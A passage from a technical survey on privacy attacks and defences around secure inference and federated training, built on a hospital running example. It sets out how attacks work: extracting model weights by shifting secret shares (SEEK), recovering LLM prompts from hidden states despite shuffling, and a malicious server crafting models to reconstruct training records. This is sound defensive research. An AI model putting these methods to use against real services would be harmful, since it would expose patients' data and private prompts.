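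At 8.9 seconds, LLaMA-7B ran about thirty times faster than under PUMA, but only part of the speedup comes from better protocols. PUMA used neither a dealer nor public weights, and Ma and colleagues used new graphics processors. Their measured times also include little network delay. For BERT-base, they estimate that 1.15 seconds would become 3.4 on a typical local network and 9.9 over a link with a 4-millisecond delay.

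The keys are a bigger obstacle. The servers cannot reuse them, so each new token needs a new set. Sending the 134 gigabytes of keys for one token takes more than two minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, and would cost about $2.70 at the two cents per gigabyte that Huang and colleagues take from Amazon's price list. A service can stockpile keys during quiet hours, but it slows down sharply if they run out. In one long-distance test with a small image classifier, throughput fell from 6 queries per second to 0.4.

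Estimates of how practical secure inference is vary with the model and with whether they include key delivery. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) estimates that secure inference takes hundreds of seconds per token and proposes trusted hardware instead. That figure is too high for the online phase of the newest systems, but about right when key delivery is included. Secure inference is already usable for a hospital's image classifier, but it is still far too slow and expensive for routine use when a large language model has to generate long answers.

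### Who has to agree

Zhou, Luo and colleagues examined 50 defences for hosted language models and found that every cryptographic one requires the provider to run the protocol. A client, such as a clinic using a commercial model through its ordinary interface, therefore cannot adopt secure inference alone.

The hospital in the running example owns its model, so it can decide to offer the service this way. It has to recruit at least one independent organisation to run a second server, and the fastest protocols require another to act as dealer. The clinics have to install software that splits their queries and recombines the answers. All the parties need to agree on the exact model and number format, since the preparation depends on both.

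The hospital also gives up some oversight, because it can no longer read the queries its model answers. Ma and colleagues note that this makes abuse harder to spot. They suggest verifying users' identities, limiting how many queries each user may send, and checking results where the system reveals them to authorised users.

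## What an attacker can still recover when inference runs under secure computation

Secure inference hides the clinic's query from the servers, but the insurer in the running example is a client, and the protocol gives it the same answers as the ordinary service did. How much secure inference helps against model inversion therefore depends on whether an attack needs only the answers, the model's weights, or the model's intermediate values.

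### Why the answers stay exposed

Secure inference makes black-box attacks neither easier nor harder for a client that follows the protocol. For each query $x$, a client of the ordinary service sees the pair $(x, f(x))$, and a client of the secure service sees the same pair plus the protocol's messages. Any client of the secure service can ignore the messages and run an attack that worked before, so its chances are no worse. If it follows the protocol, its chances are no better either, because under the simulation definition of security it could have simulated the messages from the pair.

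The only difference is that the servers compute an approximation of $f$, which hardly matters for the insurer. In the worked example, the model gave the patient's diagnosis a probability of 0.9 for a carrier and 0.2 for a non-carrier. The guess would change only if an error raised the 0.2 above 0.385, almost double. The average error in the drug-binding system was thousands of times smaller than that increase.

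The main protection that secure inference offers to patients in the training data is against attacks that need the model's weights, and it lasts only as long as the weights stay hidden. A client who sees only answers lacks the gradients that the generator-based image reconstruction attacks need. If the hospital secret-shares its weights, no single server has the weights either.

### Membership attacks on approximate answers

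Some secure systems use a crude approximation of softmax, the last step before the answer. In their SIGuard study, Wang and colleagues tested whether this distortion happens to protect the training data. They ran five membership inference attacks on confidence scores computed with the softmax approximations of four secure inference systems.

The approximations vary widely in quality. CrypTen computes $(1 + z/2^n)^{2^n}$, which approaches the true exponential as $n$ grows, and a method by Aly and Smart splits the exponential into a whole and a fractional power of two. SecureML replaces the exponential with ReLU. Piranha uses a straight line that reaches zero two units below the highest score. The table shows the accuracy of the best of the five attacks in per cent. Half of the tested records were in the training data, so guessing would score 50.

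| Dataset | Exact softmax | CrypTen | Aly and Smart | SecureML | Piranha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 60.5 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 86.6 | 59.1 |
| CIFAR-100, the same with more classes | 82.5 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 90.9 | 75.7 |
| CH-MNIST, images of colorectal tissue | 78.0 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 74.7 | 67.8 |
| Location30 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 88.7 | 86.4 |
| Texas100 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 78.4 | 75.8 | 81.3 |

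With the two accurate approximations, attack accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of its level on the ordinary model. The crude approximations raised attack accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. SecureML's version lowered it by 11 points on Location30 but raised it by 26 on CIFAR-10. A hospital therefore can't rely on approximation errors for protection, and it has good reason to want them small because they also distort the probabilities that doctors read.

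Wang and colleagues measured membership inference, not model inversion. They name attribute inference and data reconstruction as comparable risks for secure inference but did not test either. The argument from the definition of secure computation is stronger evidence about attribute inference than their experiment, because it covers every attack that uses only the model's answers.

### Telling the client less

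The hospital can restrict what the answers contain, but the restriction has to be part of the protocol. If the servers send shares of all the probabilities and the clinic's software displays only the top diagnosis, an attacker can alter the software and read the rest. To prevent this, the servers must pick the top diagnosis while the probabilities are still in shares, which takes extra comparisons.

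Returning only a label weakens attribute inference but does not prevent it. The warfarin attack used no confidence scores, only a predicted dose and the typical size of the model's errors. Suppose the service returns the patient's actual disease when the insurer enters "carrier" and a different disease when it enters "non-carrier". Suppose also that, according to error rates the hospital has published, 80 per cent of patients whom the model assigns to the first disease have that disease, as do 20 per cent of those it assigns to the second. With the same priors as before, the insurer's scores are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for "carrier" and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "non-carrier", so the probability that the patient is a carrier is 0.63, compared with 0.66 when the service returns full probabilities. The insurer learns nothing if both entries produce the same label, which will often happen when the marker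 has little influence on the diagnosis.

Rounding is even less effective against this attack, since rounding to the nearest tenth leaves scores of 0.9 and 0.2 unchanged. It hinders attackers more when they have to track small changes in a score between queries.

Query limits don't stop the insurer either, because it needs only two queries per patient. They help against attacks that take thousands or millions of queries, such as copying the model. The servers can enforce a limit under secure inference because they can count queries without reading them, but an attacker can get a higher total by using several accounts.

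### Adding noise to the answer

SIGuard, Wang and colleagues' defence, adds noise to the scores before the servers release them. It runs an existing method, MemGuard, under secret sharing. The three servers hold shares of the model's raw scores and of a small network trained to imitate a membership attacker. They use gradient descent to search for noise that leaves this network's prediction evenly split between member and non-member, keeps the top diagnosis in place and changes the probabilities as little as possible. An attacker can't average the noise away by repeating a query, because the same input always gets the same noise.

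Moving MemGuard into a secure protocol created a new leak. The original method stops searching once it finds suitable noise, so the number of steps varies from record to record. On Texas100, no training record took more than 160 steps. A server that counted the steps and colluded with the client could rule out membership for any record that took longer, without reading any values. Wang and colleagues used the same number of steps for every query, and found that 30 larger steps worked about as well as the hundreds in the original.

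One attack trains imitations of the target model and learns from their behaviour. On Location30, SIGuard reduced this attack's accuracy from 98.9 to 51.9 per cent, close to guessing. Wang and colleagues had also used the attack to choose SIGuard's settings, so this is the most favourable test. LiRA, an attack that applies a statistical test to the confidence score, kept almost all of its average accuracy on the same data, falling only from 71.7 to 71.0 per cent, so much of the underlying signal remained. SIGuard did make confident identifications much rarer. On a stricter measure, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LiRA identified nearly 10 per cent of the training records without SIGuard and less than 1 per cent with it.

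SIGuard's noise only has to fool one imitation attacker, so no theorem limits what a different attacker could learn. SIGuard also leaves the label unchanged by design, so membership attacks that use only labels are outside its scope, and the insurer can still make the label-only calculation above.

On a local network, Wang and colleagues' noise step took about 1.1 seconds for ResNet-34, an image classifier that takes 3.29 seconds to run securely without it. They report the overhead as 24.8 per cent, which is the noise step's share of the combined time; the increase over undefended inference is about a third. They also mention an overhead of around 6 per cent, which matches their results for a family of larger classifiers over a slow long-distance link, where the noise took about two minutes and a whole prediction took roughly half an hour.

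The alternative is to change how the model is trained, which requires no change to the protocol. HAMP, which trains the model to be less confident and also adjusts its answers, brought the imitation-based attack down to 50 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.5 points. DP-SGD is the only one of these controls with a mathematical bound, which holds for any number of queries. It also reduced accuracy the most in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, from 89 to 44 per cent on CIFAR-10 after the same number of passes through the data.

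### Clients that alter their shares

So far the client has followed the protocol. In many two-party systems, the client also holds one share of every intermediate value. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) shows how a client that deviates from the protocol can use those shares to extract the hospital's model weights in hybrid protocols, which combine homomorphic encryption with MPC.

In such a protocol, the server computes a linear layer's output $y$ on encrypted data, subtracts a random mask $r$, and sends the result to the client, which decrypts it to get $y - r$. The server keeps $r$, so each party holds a share of $y$. If the client adds a number $\delta$ to its share before the next step, the computation continues with $y + \delta$. The server cannot detect this because its own share does not change. The client can therefore shift any value passed between layers, though it cannot read any of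 them.

Chen and Fan describe an earlier attack of this kind, published with a system called Muse. It works only if the service returns raw scores. The attacker chooses shifts that turn the whole network into a set of linear equations, then solves them for the weights. With ten classes, each query returns ten scores, enough to recover roughly ten weights.

SEEK works even if the service returns only a label. The client first looks for shifts that leave two classes exactly tied, so that the slightest further change decides the label. It then probes one ReLU at a time. If a ReLU receives −3, raising its input by 1 or 2 changes nothing, because the ReLU still outputs zero and the tie holds. The tie breaks once the increase passes 3, so the client learns that the input was −3. If the input is positive, the client lowers it and adds the same amount to the output. The two shifts cancel out until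 they exceed the original input. Once the client knows a linear layer's inputs and outputs, it can solve for the weights with ordinary algebra. It can attack each layer separately, so a deep network offers no extra protection.

For ResNet-18, an image classifier, SEEK needed fewer than 50 queries per weight and recovered the weights with an average error below 0.03 per cent. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, put the total at about 500 million queries for 11.7 million weights. At one query per second this would take 16 years, so a query limit is a serious obstacle for a model of this size. Extracting a model with 100,000 weights at the same rate would take only about two months. Returning only the label is also a serious obstacle, because each weight then takes about 500 times as many queries as under the Muse attack with ten classes.

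A successful extraction turns black-box access into white-box access. The attacker can then run the generator-based image reconstruction attacks on their own machine, where query limits and added noise no longer apply.

The remedy is a protocol that stays secure when the client is malicious, usually by authenticating the shares. The parties hold shares of each value $y$ and of a tag $k \cdot y$, where the client does not know the key $k$. With the modulus of 101 from the earlier example, a value of 7 and a key of 12 give a tag of 84. To change the 7 into an 8 unnoticed, the client must also raise the tag by 12, and it has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing that number. Real systems use much larger numbers, so the client will almost certainly guess wrong, and the server will then stop the computation. Chen and Fan report that protocols of this type were already approaching the speed of semi-honest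 ones in 2022.

The hospital can also keep the clinic from mounting this attack alone by having two or three independent servers run the computation. The clinic then only sends shares of its query and collects shares of the answer, so it never holds an intermediate value that it could shift. The attack would require a server that breaks the rules, perhaps working with a client.

### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

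Some designers avoid the overhead of secure inference by letting a server see intermediate values in the clear. In a language model these values are called hidden states, and each layer produces one for every token, as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. One example is split inference, described earlier, in which the user runs the first layers and the cloud runs the rest. People consider it for clinical notes because they assume nobody can turn hidden states from deep in the model back into text.

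*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who knows a model's weights can recover the input from hidden states, even those in deep layers. The attack searches for input vectors that would produce the observed hidden states, then picks the tokens closest to those vectors. Because the search tends to get stuck in deep layers, the attack restricts it to combinations of a set of base vectors. From a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, it recovered a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100, a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong tokens.

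An attacker without the weights can train a translation model on examples to turn hidden states back into the prompt. This attack scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Dong and colleagues also tried four defences: storing the hidden-state values less precisely, randomly dropping some of them, adding noise to the input, and adding noise calibrated for differential privacy. None stopped the attack without greatly damaging the model's answers.

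*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method for models whose weights are public. Most current language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state of the first token depends on that token alone. The attacker runs every token in the vocabulary through the model up to the observed layer and keeps the one whose hidden state matches. With the first token fixed, the attacker does the same for the second, and so on to the end. Google's Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so recovering a 12-token prompt takes at most about 3 million trials, compared with about $10^{65}$ for trying every possible prompt of that length.

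*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack in detail. The same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware, so the attacker accepts a near match. The attacker uses a language model to try likely tokens first, which cuts the average search to about 100 tokens per position and the time for a 50-token prompt to about two minutes. In tests on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, the attack perfectly recovered every prompt from Gemma 2 and at least 99.7 per cent from Llama 3.1, at every layer tested between the 1st and the 26th.

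Layer depth made almost no difference here because the attacker repeats the model's computation instead of reversing it. Other attacks do depend on depth. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that early layers are more vulnerable, with accuracy above 90 per cent for two of its three attacks. However, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recommends treating last-layer hidden states as no less sensitive than the text itself.

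### Shuffled values

Several schemes combine secret sharing or encryption with shuffling. They keep values secret in the linear layers but reveal them in a random order at the resource-intensive non-linear steps. *PermLLM* (2024) states that its protocol is not provably secure in the information-theoretic sense and relies on the number of possible orders, which is more than $2^{117}$ for the attention scores. *CENTAUR* (2024) describes tests in which attacks recovered over 90 per cent of the private text from unshuffled values but produced only garbled output from shuffled ones.

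Those attacks were not designed for shuffled values. The matching attack of Thomas and colleagues needs only small changes to handle them, and it does not have to work out the order. If the scheme shuffles the tokens' positions, the attacker compares each candidate with all the observed hidden states, since only one of them can depend on a single token. If the scheme shuffles the numbers within each hidden state, the attacker sorts both lists before comparing them. For example, (0.7, 0.3, −1.2) and (0.3, −1.2, 0.7) both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7). With both kinds of shuffling, the attack still recovered 97.6 to 99.9 per cent of prompts perfectly, depending on the model and layer.

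STIP and Centaur, two of the schemes under attack, also withhold the table that turns tokens into input vectors. This is a weak obstacle because many models reuse the table in their last layer, which the server holds in shuffled form. The schemes' designers also cited a theorem that shuffled values are, on average, less correlated with the input than a single random weighted sum of the input is. But Thomas and colleagues point out that even one such sum can be enough to tell candidate tokens apart, so a low average correlation doesn't prevent an attacker from checking guesses one by one.

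How much the attack matters depends on who sees the shuffled values. STIP reveals them to the server that runs the model, and Centaur reveals them to the model's developer, so both schemes expose the user's prompt. PermLLM reveals them to the user, who already knows the prompt, so the attack threatens the prompt only if the user delegates that role to someone else. The more pressing question with PermLLM is what the user can learn about the weights.

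Kim and Lee examine what a client can recover from SAFHIRE, a secure inference scheme. The server evaluates each linear layer on encrypted data, shuffles the outputs and sends them to the client, which decrypts them, applies ReLU and sends them back encrypted. The client can send any numbers it likes. If it sends 1 for the first input and 0 for the rest, the layer outputs its first column of weights plus the offsets. Suppose the offsets are zero and the column is (2, 5, 1). The client might receive the shuffled, approximate values (5.1, 0.9, 2.2), which it rounds and sorts to get (1, 2, 5), the column's weights in sorted order.

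Rounding always removes the encryption noise, because the scheme gives correct results only if that noise stays below half a rounding step. Recovering a layer with $d$ inputs takes $d + 1$ queries, one of them for the offsets. Kim and Lee recovered the sorted values of all 21 layers of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with 5,712 queries and no errors.

This falls short of white-box access, since the client learns which weights each column contains but not which output the column belongs to. But it is enough to recognise a model. Kim and Lee could tell 20 separately trained copies apart and correctly traced 15 fine-tuned models to their originals. If the original is public, an attacker can start from its weights, and Dong and colleagues use this kind of relationship to attack models whose weights they don't have.

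More noise stopped the attack only at a level that also made the classifier less accurate. With noise at 100 times the limit for exact results, the attack still identified every model, and the classifier kept its accuracy of 82.2 per cent. At 1,000 times the limit, identification fell to chance, but accuracy also fell to 59 per cent.

Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, found a related weakness in KV-Cloak, a scheme that protects the cache where a language model stores values for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. KV-Cloak mixes each block of 16 tokens with secret matrices and shuffles its 16 rows afresh, which can be done in about 21 trillion ways. But if an attacker submits a prompt that repeats a single token, all the rows are identical, and shuffling changes only the position of a marker that the scheme adds to one row. The attacker then sees just 16 different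 results, and the differences between them reveal the secret matrices.

One prompt of 2,048 tokens was enough to set up the attack in all 100 trials. The attacker could then recover every token in 3,000 real user prompts, on each of 11 models. The attack does not reveal the order of tokens within a block, but a language model could restore most of the meaning.

The attacker needs read access to the cache, and the victim's request must use the same secret matrices. When Yi and colleagues replaced the matrices, recovery fell to 0.4 per cent until the attacker sent a new probe. They found the same collapse in the number of distinguishable orders in PermLLM, but did not carry out the full recovery there. Their fix is to drop shuffling and encrypt the cache in the standard way.

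### Compressing or dividing the hidden states

Another approach is to remove information from the hidden states before they leave the user's device. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, insert small trained modules that compress each hidden state into a much shorter list of numbers. This compression preserves common words better than rare ones such as drug names. The modules reduced the recovery of sensitive tokens by 15 to 35 per cent and increased response time by less than 9 per cent.

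Noorbakhsh and colleagues also tested modules that add a learned change to the hidden state instead of replacing it. With these modules, the attacker used during training recovered about 50 per cent of tokens, but a newly trained attacker recovered more than 85 per cent because the change was reversible and had removed no information. A defence tested only against the attacker it was trained against, as in the first SIGuard result, may be much weaker than it appears.

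*Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) divides the prompt among several servers by token position. Each server computes on unencrypted hidden states but sees only some of them. If a server receives the states for positions 3, 5 and 10 of a 12-token prompt, the matching attack has to guess the first three tokens together, because the state at position 3 depends on all of them. With Gemma 2's vocabulary, there are about $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ combinations to try. Position 5 adds two unknown tokens, and position 10 adds another five, which have about $10^{27}$ possible combinations. The last two tokens do not affect any state that this server sees.

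Cascade, which uses no cryptography, runs up to 100 times faster than MPC schemes and sends less than a 150th as much data. Thomas and colleagues report that, if the positions are divided suitably, it withstands both this extended matching attack and existing attacks that train a model to reverse hidden states.

This evidence covers only particular attacks and does not guarantee security. The counts above treat all tokens as equally likely, but real text is predictable, and suggestions from a language model already shortened the original search more than a thousandfold. The 2026 attacks on SAFHIRE and KV-Cloak exploit shuffling, so they do not test Cascade. Cascade also assumes that the servers do not combine their hidden states, because together they would have all of them and could run the original attack.

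Cascade gives every server the model's weights, so at best it protects the person whose prompt the servers are processing. If the model was trained on clinical notes, any server could still try to extract them from the weights.

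## Training on pooled data with secure aggregation or secure computation

The hospital trained its model jointly with two partner hospitals, and patients' records can leak during training, before anyone queries the model. Joint training usually takes the form of federated learning, in which a server sends every participant the current model, each participant computes an update from its own records, and the server averages the updates into a new model for the next round. The records stay where they are, but the updates can reveal them. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates, and training entirely under MPC hides every update from everyone.

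### What one update reveals

A linear layer's gradients reveal a record that is alone in its batch, because the weight gradients are the record multiplied by the offset gradient.

Suppose each record holds a patient's age in decades, blood pressure in centimetres of mercury, and a 1 or 0 for the genetic marker. Patient A's record is (6, 14, 1) and the multiplier is 0.1, so the hospital sends weight gradients of (0.6, 1.4, 0.1) and an offset gradient of 0.1. Dividing the weight gradients by the offset gradient recovers the record.

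Division no longer recovers a patient's record when the batch includes a second patient. Suppose patient B is (4, 12, 0) with a multiplier of 0.3, which adds (1.2, 3.6, 0) to the first total and 0.3 to the second. The totals become (1.8, 5.0, 0.1) and 0.4, and dividing them gives (4.5, 12.5, 0.25), a blend that matches neither patient. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes separating such blends as the central difficulty for attacks of this type.

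The gradient of a large layer contains many blends of the training records in different proportions, and an attacker can try to separate the records as software separates voices picked up by several microphones. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *LOKI*, report that this works for up to 1,024 images at once. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) explains that the attacker can usually tell how many records to look for because, without added noise, the batch size equals the rank of the layer's gradient matrix (the number of its independent rows).

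Many networks do not begin with a linear layer. For those, the attacker can start from a random record, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the record until this gradient matches the observed one, $g$:

$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \|\nabla L(x) - g\|^2.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. The search becomes harder as batches grow. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best method available at the time recovered 28 per cent of a batch of 48 photographs. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit at batches of fewer than 64. A hospital training on large scans might use batches small enough to fall within that range.

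### Masks that cancel

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed the protocol on which most later ones build. They had phones in mind, where an update can reveal individual words that someone has typed. Each pair of participants $u$ and $v$ agrees on a random mask $s_{u,v}$, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. With updates $x_u$ and a modulus $R$, participant $u$ computes

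$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R.$$

The masks cancel when the server adds all the $y_u$. Real updates contain millions of fractions, which participants first round to whole numbers. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which applies the method to recordings of brain activity, uses a modulus of $2^{32}$. The full protocol adds a private mask for each participant and runs as follows.

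1. *Keys.* Each hospital creates two pairs of keys and publishes the public halves through the server. Any two hospitals can combine their keys into a shared secret that the server cannot compute. One pair of keys produces the masks and the other encrypts messages between hospitals.
2. *Shares.* Each hospital draws a private mask. It splits this mask and its masking key into secret shares and sends them, encrypted, to the other hospitals.
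3. *Masked updates.* Each hospital adds all its masks to its update and sends the result to the server.
4. *Consistency check.* The server announces which hospitals have reported, and they sign the list. The protocol needs this step only if the server might break the rules.
5. *Unmasking.* For every hospital that reported, the others send the server their shares of its private mask. For every hospital that dropped out, they send their shares of its masking key instead.

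In the following example the three updates are 4, 7 and −2, and the modulus is 101.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 4 | 7 | −2 | 9 |
| Mask of hospitals 1 and 2 | +30 | −30 | | 0 |
| Mask of hospitals 1 and 3 | +85 | | −85 | 0 |
| Mask of hospitals 2 and 3 | | +52 | −52 | 0 |
| Private mask | +11 | +40 | +72 | 22 |
| Number sent to the server | 29 | 69 | 34 | 31 |

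The server subtracts the private masks from the total, 31 − 22 = 9, and learns nothing else about the three updates.

Suppose hospital 3 loses its connection before step 3. The server holds 29 + 69 = 98, which still includes the masks 85 and 52 that hospital 3 would have cancelled. The other two hospitals send the server their shares of hospital 3's masking key, and the server uses them to recompute both masks. Subtracting 85, 52 and the private masks 11 and 40 from 98 leaves −90, which is 11 modulo 101, the sum of 4 and 7.

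The private masks matter if hospital 3 was only slow, as *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains. When its message arrives, the server already knows the hospital's other masks, 85 and 52. Without the private mask of 72, the server could remove those two and read −2, but with it the server gets only 70. This protection requires that nobody reveals both the private mask and the masking key of the same hospital, which is why the hospitals sign the list in step 4.

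Masking adds little overhead compared with secure inference. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that a participant transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection when there are 1,024 participants and about a million 16-bit parameters. The factor is 1.98 for 16,384 participants and a model 16 times as large.

### What the sum gives away

The protection depends on how many participants are independent. If the server's operator also controls hospitals 2 and 3, it can subtract their 7 and −2 from 9 to get hospital 1's update. Hospitals 2 and 3 could do the same without the server's help, because they receive the new model after each round and can work out the sum from how it changed. With only two participants, each learns the other's update.

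A server could also invent participants. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a public register of identities, so that each hospital can verify whose keys it has received. Registration is easy for three hospitals that know each other but much harder for a million phones. Tolerating dropouts weakens the protection against collusion. In *LightSecAgg*'s three-participant example, a protocol that tolerates one dropout protects against only one dishonest participant.

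Even when nobody colludes, the sum of a few updates is the gradient of a slightly larger batch. If each of the three hospitals trains on 8 records, the server sees a gradient over 24, which is small enough for the search described above. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested a server that inverts only summed gradients and found that they still carried enough information about the distribution of the data for the attack to work. This result is weaker than recovering a named patient's record, but it shows that a sum over a small group does not protect the group as a whole.

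Repeated rounds also help the attacker. If hospital 3 misses a round and the other updates have barely changed, the server can compare the sum with hospital 3 (9) to the sum without it (11) and infer that hospital 3 contributed about −2. *Armadillo* (2025) cites evidence that a server can infer participants' data from many such sums. It also cites a proposal to prevent this by fixing in advance which participants appear together.

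### Servers that send crafted models

This section has so far assumed that the server follows the rules. But the server chooses the model that participants train, which gives it indirect control over their updates.

Fowl and colleagues used this control to separate the records in a batch. In the example with patients A and B, suppose the server gives two outputs of the layer identical weights, so that both add up a patient's three numbers, but different thresholds. The first output is active for sums above 15 and the second for sums above 18, and an inactive ReLU produces no gradient. The sum is 21 for A and 16 for B, so both patients contribute to the first output's gradient, but only A contributes to the second's. The first output therefore gives the same blend as before, (1.8, 5.0, 0.1) and 0.4, while the second gives (0.6, 1.4, 0.1) and 0.1. Subtracting the second result from the first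 leaves (1.2, 3.6, 0) and 0.3, and dividing (1.2, 3.6, 0) by 0.3 gives B's record. The server also has to give both outputs the same weights in the next layer, so that each patient's multiplier is the same for both.

Fowl and colleagues placed a layer in front of a standard image classifier to compare each photograph's average brightness with 128 thresholds. This let the server recover most of a batch of 64 photographs almost exactly. In a variant that adds only about 1 per cent more parameters, the server picks one narrow range of brightness and waits for a batch in which exactly one image falls within it. This variant recovered an exact copy of one photograph from a gradient computed over 16,384. The server can tune the range so that about one batch in four leaks an image, whatever the batch size.

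Secure aggregation does not stop this attack, because the server can apply it to the sum. It hides which participant an image came from, unless the image itself identifies its owner. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that the server can remove that anonymity by sending different models to different participants. For example, hospital 1 gets the real model, while hospitals 2 and 3 get one whose first layer outputs zero for every input, so their gradients are also zero. The server then receives 4 + 0 + 0 = 4, which is hospital 1's gradient. This method works for any number of participants and even with a flawless aggregation protocol, because the protocol is only meant to prevent leaks beyond the sum.

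Hospitals 2 and 3 could notice that their gradients are all zero. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a stealthier version that suppresses the gradients of only two parameters in the other participants' models. The server trains the target's model so that these two parameters receive a gradient only if one particular record is in the batch. This membership test was about 99 per cent accurate for batches of up to 128 images. Its errors were all false alarms, often set off by similar images.

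Zhao and colleagues extended the idea to all participants at once. Their server gives each participant its own small set of working image filters and sets the rest to zero, so each participant's gradients occupy a different part of the sum. The attack also works when participants take several training steps before reporting, where earlier methods failed.

The methods of Fowl and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues usually require inserting extra layers, which participants might notice. Gong and colleagues change only parameters. They set the thresholds in an existing linear layer deep in the network, so division returns the values entering that layer instead of the image. Because images compress well, they then try to recover the image by searching those that could have produced these values for one that needs the fewest frequency components to describe.

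| Attack | What the server changes | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues | Adds a layer with 128 thresholds | One gradient over 64 photographs | Most photographs recovered almost exactly |
| Fowl and colleagues, narrow range | Adds about 1 per cent more parameters | One gradient over 16,384 photographs | One exact copy |
| Pasquini and colleagues, zero gradients | Parameters, different for the target | Any number of participants | The target's complete update |
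| Pasquini and colleagues, membership | Parameters, different for the target | Batches of up to 128 images | About 99 per cent accuracy |
| Zhao and colleagues | Adds layers, with different filters for each participant | 100 participants with 64 images each | 5,290 of 6,400 images (83 per cent), each traced to its owner |
| Gong and colleagues | Parameters, different for each participant | 10 participants with 32 or 64 images each | Average quality of 53.7 and 51.9 decibels |

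Gong and colleagues measure image quality as a signal-to-noise ratio. At 20 decibels the typical pixel is off by a tenth of the brightness range, and at 40 by a hundredth. Their averages may combine near-perfect copies, which score around 100, with failures that score 10 or 15, so they do not show how many images the server recovered. Zhao and colleagues' method averaged about 7 decibels in the same test. Without secure aggregation, the new attack averaged 121 decibels on batches of 32 photographs of skin lesions and 38 on batches of 256.

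These experiments used four-layer networks, so they are weaker evidence about the much deeper models common in radiology. They still show that neither large batches nor a fixed architecture is a reliable defence. An intruder who controls the server for a single round can also carry out the attack by sending out a crafted model.

### Checking the model and adding noise

The attacks of Pasquini and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues, and that of Gong and colleagues under secure aggregation, require participants to receive different models. Participants can stop these attacks by making sure they all have the same model. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that each participant sign a fingerprint of its model and send it to all the others, which adds a round of messages. Alternatively, each pair of participants can compute its mask from both their shared secret and the model. If hospital 1 has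 the real model and gets a mask of 30, while hospital 2 has an altered model and gets 77, the masks no longer cancel. The server then gets 9 + 30 − 77, which is 63 modulo 101, and learns nothing from it.

Later protocols include such checks. In *Armadillo*, the participants who help with decryption compare fingerprints and exclude anyone whose model differs from the majority's. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) sends authentication codes through several intermediate servers, and participants who receive conflicting codes withdraw. In *NOMAI* (2026), committees hold the model only as secret shares. They combine the differences between their copies using random multipliers and continue only if the result is zero.

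None of these checks stops a server that sends the same crafted model to everyone, as in the attack by Fowl and colleagues. Participants can reject an unfamiliar architecture, but altered parameters are hard to recognise, and a layer can train normally until the server attacks. In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) study how to detect such manipulation.

Noise can protect participants even if nobody notices the attack. But if the server is responsible for adding it after summing, a dishonest server can leave it out. Participants therefore have to add noise to their own updates before masking them. Each can add enough to protect its own update, or all can add smaller amounts that add up to enough.

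Splitting the required noise among participants preserves much more accuracy than having each add the full amount. If the guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of 10, then 100 participants can each add noise with a standard deviation of 1, because the standard deviation of summed independent noise grows with the square root of the number of contributors. If each added the full 10, the sum would have a standard deviation of 100. With three hospitals the reduction is much smaller, since each would still have to add noise of about 5.8.

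When participants share the noise, each of the 100 updates carries noise of only 1, which is all that protects an update if the server isolates it. The participants therefore still need to check that their models match. The guarantee also weakens if colluding participants leave out their share of the noise.

The amount of noise needed depends on the attack. In a test by Fowl and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 left private images visible. Gong and colleagues recovered images at about 20 decibels from updates with ε = 10, and stronger noise significantly reduced the accuracy of the trained model.

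### Training without revealing any update

Under full MPC training, the hospitals secret-share their records among several servers, which carry out every training step on the shares. For logistic regression, a one-layer model that outputs a probability, the servers compute

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \nabla_w L = (p - y)\,x,$$

where $y$ is the true label and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. They then subtract a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. All these values stay in shares until training ends, so gradient inversion has nothing to work on, and no single server can read or choose the model that the others train.

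In 2021, Pasquini and colleagues judged training under secure multi-party computation too inefficient for practical use. Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues note in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) that research on it still tends to use very small models. Secure inference with ResNet-50 takes about 2.5 seconds per image on a local network. At that speed, ten passes over 100,000 X-rays would take roughly 29 days. Computing gradients would add to that time, though large batches would reduce it.

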